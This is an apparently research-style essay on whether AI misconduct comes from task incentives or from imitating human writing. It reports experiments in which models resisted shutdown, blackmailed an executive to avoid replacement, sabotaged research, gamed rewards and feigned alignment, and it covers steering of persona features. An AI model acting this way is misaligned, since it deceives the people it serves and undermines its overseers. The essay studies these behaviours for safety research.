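If rewards for finishing tasks cause models to resist shutdown, more reinforcement learning might make the problem worse. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning based on human ratings.

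In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning were more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover evading shutdown, self-copying, deception and similar behavior. Comparing finished models from different companies would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because such models also differ in their data, size and safety training.

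*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reduced this problem by running the benchmark on versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of its training. It used a judge model to check each response for instrumental reasoning.

| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
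| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems. Instrumental reasoning became more common at first, but by the end it was rarer than before this stage began. So in this model, more reward for correct results did not steadily increase instrumental reasoning.

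The exact rates are uncertain, partly because a second judge model agreed with the first on only 55 percent of responses at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. If the model learned to reason for longer during training, it may have hit this limit before reaching any conclusion. The benchmark scores what a model writes about a scenario, whereas the models in Palisade's tests could disable a real script. Reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools for taking such actions might have a different effect.

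### What behavior can't show about motives

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns many different final goals, but most of these experiments show only that an action was useful for the task at hand. Commenters on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post disagreed about how much this matters. Some considered a model that avoids shutdown to finish an assigned task much safer than one that values its survival in every situation, because a user can tell the first model that shutdown takes priority. Others replied that a model could conclude on each new task that staying on is useful, and so resist shutdown in many situations without any lasting desire to survive.

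The second group is right that this would be instrumental convergence, since the thesis doesn't require a lasting desire to survive. But a test of convergence would have to give the same model many goals while keeping the off switch the same, including some goals that shutdown would help achieve, such as saving electricity. If the model resisted shutdown when staying on helped it achieve its goal and complied otherwise, that would be much stronger evidence than any single task can provide.

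These tests also provide little evidence about goals a model might have acquired in training. Mia Hopman and colleagues looked for such goals in March 2026, using realistic situations in which agents could secretly protect themselves or acquire resources. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that Hopman's team found low rates of scheming, which depended heavily on whether the prompt encouraged the agent to act independently. A test like *ShutdownMod* would also miss an agent that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown.

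Models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such recognition in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can recognize a test without its transcript showing it. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Adding the shutdown exchange raised the average for the developer sessions from 0.43 to 0.79. Genuine transcripts in a separate collection averaged 0.81, however, which suggests that the two models overestimate this probability for almost any transcript.

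Role-play is harder to rule out. Even if researchers remove a fictional character from the prompt, the helpful assistant may itself be a character that the model learned to produce from human text. Such a character could respond to incentives as a person would. A conscientious employee in a novel, for instance, might break a rule when nothing else would save the project, but not take a shortcut that wouldn't help. *Instrumental Choices* therefore shows that incentives affect what models do, but the models may have learned to respond to them by imitating people.

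Imitation might also explain why some models protect other models. Fortune (2026) reported that University of California researchers observed this behavior and suggested that models may have learned it from human writing, in which people protect loved ones and even strangers. A model's incentive to finish its own task doesn't obviously explain this behavior. Testing the researchers' suggestion would require changing the training text, because changing the prompt doesn't change what the model has already learned.

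## Blackmail and broad misconduct: tests that change the training data

Researchers can test whether a model learned a behavior from human writing by changing the text it is trained on. Several teams have done this, some to explain why language models blackmailed people in an experiment, and others to study models that became broadly malicious after learning a single bad habit.

### The blackmail experiment

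In 2025, Anthropic and outside collaborators published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 language models from seven developers. Each model handled email at a fictional company, which had given it the mission of promoting American industrial competitiveness. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a news summary of the study, the model then learned from emails that the company was turning to a "global perspective", that it would immediately be replaced with a newer version, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, was hiding an affair. The researchers also ruled out milder options by telling the model that the company's decision makers were unavailable and would not change their minds.

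All 16 models blackmailed Kyle in at least some runs, threatening to reveal the affair if he went ahead. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 percent, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

The researchers varied whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether its mission conflicted with the company's new direction. Either condition alone could produce harmful behavior. When neither was present, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

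An incentive-level explanation fits these results. Being replaced would stop the model from pursuing its mission, and blackmail looked like the only effective way to prevent that. In an example from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote that its primary goal was to serve American interests and that decommissioning "would end my ability to do so". This reasoning is close to the argument for instrumental convergence.

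But imitation could also explain the results. Removing the threat and the conflict removes both the incentive and the plot. The story is then just about an office where an executive is having an affair, and a model that continues stories in familiar ways would be unlikely to make the computer a villain.

The conditions with only one of the two factors, a threat of replacement or a change in the company's direction, are more informative. If a model faces replacement by a successor that would serve the mission equally well, devotion to the mission gives it little reason to resist, so blackmail points to a wish to survive or to the imitation of a character who has one. If the company changes direction but keeps the model, the model has a reason to interfere even though its survival isn't at stake. Harmful behavior occurred in both conditions, so neither devotion to the mission nor a real or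 imitated wish to survive can explain all of it.

In Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, Sharan Maiya, who studies how developers train a model's character, says such experiments build toward a climax in which the AI does something bad, so it isn't surprising when it does. The fictional company's email system contained only 11 emails, and when asked, Claude Opus said 65 percent of the time that it thought it was in an evaluation. However, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it concluded that the situation was real than when it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was knowingly playing along, though a model can also continue a story without recognizing it as one.

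Nor does the number of models settle the matter, since the 16 probably learned from overlapping web text.

### Where Anthropic thinks the blackmail came from

Anthropic's researchers considered three explanations for this behavior. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded it by mistake. Other training, such as rewards for completing tasks, might have generalized badly. Safety training might also have left gaps, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues now think the third explanation accounts for most of the behavior. On this view, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave.

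Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Researchers ran a scaled-down version of this training on a smaller model to see its effect. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that misconduct fell slightly and soon leveled off. Misconduct should have risen if the safety training had been rewarding it.

A related test, in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, provided more direct evidence of imitation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", although it still misbehaved often under its own name. The name doesn't change what the AI can gain by sabotage, so an incentive can't explain the difference. Apparently, safety training had linked good conduct to a character called Claude and had less effect when the model played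 another character.

Anthropic has good evidence that its safety training didn't cause the blackmail, but less evidence against the second explanation, that its other rewards contributed. The smaller training run focused on safety data, and a later reinforcement learning run used tasks that target harmlessness, so neither would reveal much about the effect of rewarding an agent for finishing long tasks.

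### Stories, reasons and examples

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of additional training. The first three rows of the table give the average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row gives the rate of blackmail alone, from a different set of experiments.

| Added training material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
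| Examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the AI's values | 22% | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories about well-behaved AIs | 65% | 19% |

The first row shows misconduct falling by only seven percentage points, which is surprising because the training examples closely resembled the tests and every one showed an AI behaving well. Examples that gave ethical reasons for the same choices reduced misconduct much more.

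In the advice examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. These examples reduced misconduct about as much as the largest set of temptation examples, with about 1/28 as much data. They also improved the model's conduct on a broader audit more than the temptation examples did. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such temptations, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

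The researchers trained the model on stories and on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. This training came before the model learned to act as an assistant, and its benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never committed blackmail in this test.

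These results show that changing the training text can change the behavior even when the incentive in the test stays the same. Science fiction may still not have caused the misbehavior, since stories of good behavior might counteract a tendency that came from somewhere else. Testing whether it did requires removing the existing science fiction from the training data.

### Removing AI from the training text

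In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text about menacing nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000, and repeated other documents to replace what they removed. The last two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One model's artificial documents described AIs that misbehaved in high-stakes situations, while the other's described AIs that considered misbehaving and chose not to.

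The models then answered two sets of questions, 4,174 in total, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable action. The unacceptable action always offered something useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set but not those in the second, which came from textbooks.

| Training text | Unacceptable choices, first set | Unacceptable choices, textbook set |
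|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four models faced the same choices, so the differences must come from training. Removing discussion of AI from the training data reduced unacceptable choices by 14 and 18 percentage points, which supports the idea that models learn some misconduct from what people write about AI. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

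The bad stories had a limited effect. A model that guessed would choose the unacceptable action half the time, so a rate of 45 percent doesn't indicate a strong tendency to misbehave. Adding more bad examples raised the rate by six points on familiar situations and not at all on the textbook questions. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations they didn't cover.

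All four models then received the same assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still made unacceptable choices 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about misbehaving AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. When they added the bad examples near the end of pretraining instead, some of the harm lasted through the assistant training.

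The models were too small to carry out long tasks, so the experiment measured only their written choices. They received no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so it is unknown how much the good stories would help after a long period of training that rewards results. Each version was trained only once because of the cost, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

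### Broad misconduct from insecure code

Text used in later training can also have unexpected effects. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests and answers. The answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. Of the models they tested, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed it most strongly, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

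The experiment had two controls. Training on secure code did not produce broad misconduct, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. In the second control, the model learned to write exactly the same answers, so learning to produce flawed code can't be sufficient for the wider misconduct. The misconduct depended on what the code implied about its author, who is probably malicious if they plant flaws secretly but not if they supply them for a lesson.

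The protection was incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version and found almost no misconduct with the usual questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the classroom requests from training, 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

Mixing in harmless data can also hide the problem. In one experiment, 90 percent of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. GPT-4o trained on this mix gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the usual questions, but to 25 percent when asked to format its answers as Python code. A developer who ran only the usual test would have concluded that the model was safe. The model had learned to misbehave in a certain context, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it pursues a single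 goal everywhere.

### Persona features inside the network

OpenAI researchers looked for the mechanism inside GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the first network's internal activity into simpler parts. If x is the list of numbers that represents this activity at one point in the text, the autoencoder approximates it as

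x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction that often corresponds to a recognizable concept, and each f is how strongly that concept is present. Only a few of the f's differ from zero at any point. Researchers call these parts features.

The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues compared their strength before and after training on bad advice, and picked out the 1,000 that had increased most. They then tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the network's activity:

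x′ = x + α · d.

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. Ten features had a strong influence on misconduct. Strengthening the most influential one made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This feature responded most strongly to passages where morally questionable characters speak, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm.

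Wang and colleagues suggest that the network learned to represent many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. Steering is better evidence for this explanation than a correlation would be, because changing the feature changed the behavior.

O3-mini also became broadly misaligned when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for wrong answers. A reward is a number and contains far less information about malice than thousands of written examples, so the model probably already had a representation of a malicious character that the reward could strengthen. In its working notes, it sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona".

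*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a later study of four models with downloadable weights, connects the features to pretraining text. Steering individual features made previously well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62 percent of their answers. The researchers searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

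The search identified where such characters appear, but it didn't test what would happen if a developer removed them. Tice and colleagues came closer to testing this, and found that training a model on text about well-behaved AIs did not protect it from emergent misalignment. One possible reason is that the many human villains in web text are enough to produce the misalignment.

### When reward hacking spreads

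Betley's team chose the bad examples deliberately, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that similar misconduct can begin with ordinary rewards. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage.

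The researchers reduced this spread by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but its wider misconduct fell greatly. The tasks rewarded the same cheats with or without this prompt, so the reward alone can't explain the difference.

This failure therefore has two stages with different explanations. The model cheated because cheating was rewarded. Cheating then led to sabotage because of an association the model learned from human writing, where people who cheat when it is forbidden are often dishonest in other ways. Cheating that is allowed does not suggest this wider dishonesty.

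OpenAI found a milder effect when Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. The model became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but it gave no misaligned answers on their main test. The two companies used different models, tasks and tests, so it is hard to tell why the results differed. The toxic persona feature also became more active in OpenAI's model, which suggests that training it to cheat had moved it somewhat toward broad misconduct.

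Inoculation has side effects. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. After training on another model's false answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6 percent of the time when it saw that prompt again. The rate was 11.6 percent after training on its own false answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, and in that case prompts that only resembled the original had no visible effect. In other experiments, even an instruction to be honest could trigger misconduct in an inoculated model.

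### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) combines these findings into a general theory. In this theory, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and machines. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. To predict the effect of training on a particular answer to a request, one asks what sort of character would answer that way.

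Bayes' rule gives a simplified version of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network initially assigns a 1 percent probability to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious character plants a flaw in half of its programs, and a well-meaning one leaves a flaw by accident in 1 percent of its programs. One flawed program raises the probability of malice to about 34 percent, and a second raises it to about 96 percent. If the user asks for flawed code, both characters will supply it, so the probability stays at 1 percent.

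The theory also explains behavior that no reward seems to favor. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's working notes with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example from writing about dangerous AI. It is hard to imagine a training task at Anthropic that would reward this answer. However, the opening phrase already implied a secret goal, so the result shows where the model got its answer but not that it had such a goal.

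Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their theory is. At one extreme, the network has no aims and simulates the Assistant much as an operating system runs a program. At the other, the network has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. In an intermediate case, a simple mechanism might switch between personas to meet a training objective that none of the personas has, such as keeping users engaged.

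Some evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that the network only predicts text. In one test, the Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to be the user's. The user described two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 liked and one that it disliked, and said that a coin toss would decide between them. The researchers then had the network continue the user's message. In one example, it gave an 88 percent probability to the result that led to the preferred task and 1 percent to the other. The pretrained version usually gave both results about even odds.

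The theory's flexibility is also a weakness. Marks and colleagues attribute strange mistakes, such as miscounting letters, to a network that fails to simulate its character well. That is reasonable for miscounting, which has a known cause in the tokenizer, but the same explanation could excuse almost any behavior that doesn't fit a persona. The theory is strongest where it makes a definite prediction, for example that changing only the stated purpose of insecure code in the training data should change how the model behaves elsewhere.

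The persona theory is compatible with some incentive-level explanations, since blackmail could serve a goal that the model acquired by imitating someone. But the theory may become less accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning, which could build goal-directed behavior that doesn't come from any persona. Marks and colleagues did not find that the theory became less accurate during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

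### Would a pure imitator be safe?

If models learn misconduct from people, imitation may also limit how bad that misconduct can get. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept humanity's extinction if they had that control. A system that gained control and accepted extinction would be easy to distinguish from a human, and imitation training discourages such differences.

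Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments against this view. One is that an imitator might come to believe it is writing the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continue the story by taking over. They answer that a human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would work in the real world, so an imitator of that author couldn't either.

Another argument is that a network could contain a hidden agent that imitates well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that such an agent would contribute nothing during training except to approve the output of the part that does the imitating, so training should replace it with something simpler or more useful. They also see no reason for the agent to believe in a future beyond the current prediction, since planning for one wouldn't make that prediction more accurate.

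The main objection is to the first premise. Nobody has ever been able to take over the world, so the fact that nobody has done it doesn't show what people would do with that much power. Some would probably use it to rule over everyone else. A faithful imitator run as many fast copies could have abilities that no person in its training data had, and it isn't clear what imitating a human would then mean. This objection weakens the claim that an imitator wouldn't seize control more than it weakens the claim about extinction, which also relies on most people's unwillingness to let humanity die out. Cohen and Hutter could add that a system with ordinary human abilities is unlikely to acquire such power.

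Even if their argument succeeds, it does not rule out any of the misconduct described above. People blackmail each other, cheat and sabotage projects, so a perfect imitator would sometimes do the same.

The argument also doesn't cover current AI agents, which are no longer pure imitators after reinforcement learning. The usual safeguard is to penalize KL divergence from the original model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent if the original model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person. A careful predictor can't rule out much in a situation it has never seen. If it gives a harmful action a probability of one in a thousand, always taking that action adds only log 1,000, or about 6.9 units, of divergence, and a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty.

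### Which other architectures could share this failure

A system that never learned from human text or behavior would lack this route to misconduct. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have reached superhuman level at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without human games to copy. A network trained this way could still resist replacement if resisting improved its score.

The two-stage failure that MacDiarmid and colleagues found should carry over only in part. A planner trained without any text could learn to cheat on a flawed test, but nothing in its training would connect cheating with sabotage or cruelty. Its misconduct should stay close to the behavior the reward favors.

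A language model could still learn misbehavior from human text without a transformer or if it generated text in a different order. A diffusion language model trains on the same stories about villains as an autoregressive one, and it can learn that people who plant flaws in code tend to be malicious. The architecture and the order of generation matter less than whether the system uses what it learned from text to choose its actions. An objective-driven planner that used human writing only to predict people would not become more inclined to blackmail anyone by training on text about blackmail. If engineers instead used a language model to score the planner's plans, that model's associations could influence every choice.

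The models that Wang, Dubiński and Tice studied all write from left to right, so their results don't show that the effect occurs in other architectures. Researchers could test this with fairly little effort by using Betley's data to train two copies of LLaDA, a diffusion model, one on the insecure code and the other on the same code with the educational requests. If only the first copy became malicious on unrelated questions, the same associations would probably explain the effect in a model that doesn't write one token after another. If neither became malicious, researchers would first have to check that both had learned to write the insecure code.

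Like the failure, remedies that work through text are limited to models that understand language. Stories about admirable AIs might improve a diffusion model's behavior, and telling it that a cheat is permitted might keep the cheating from leading to broader misconduct. Neither could help a planner that doesn't understand language, so its designers would have to correct the reward.
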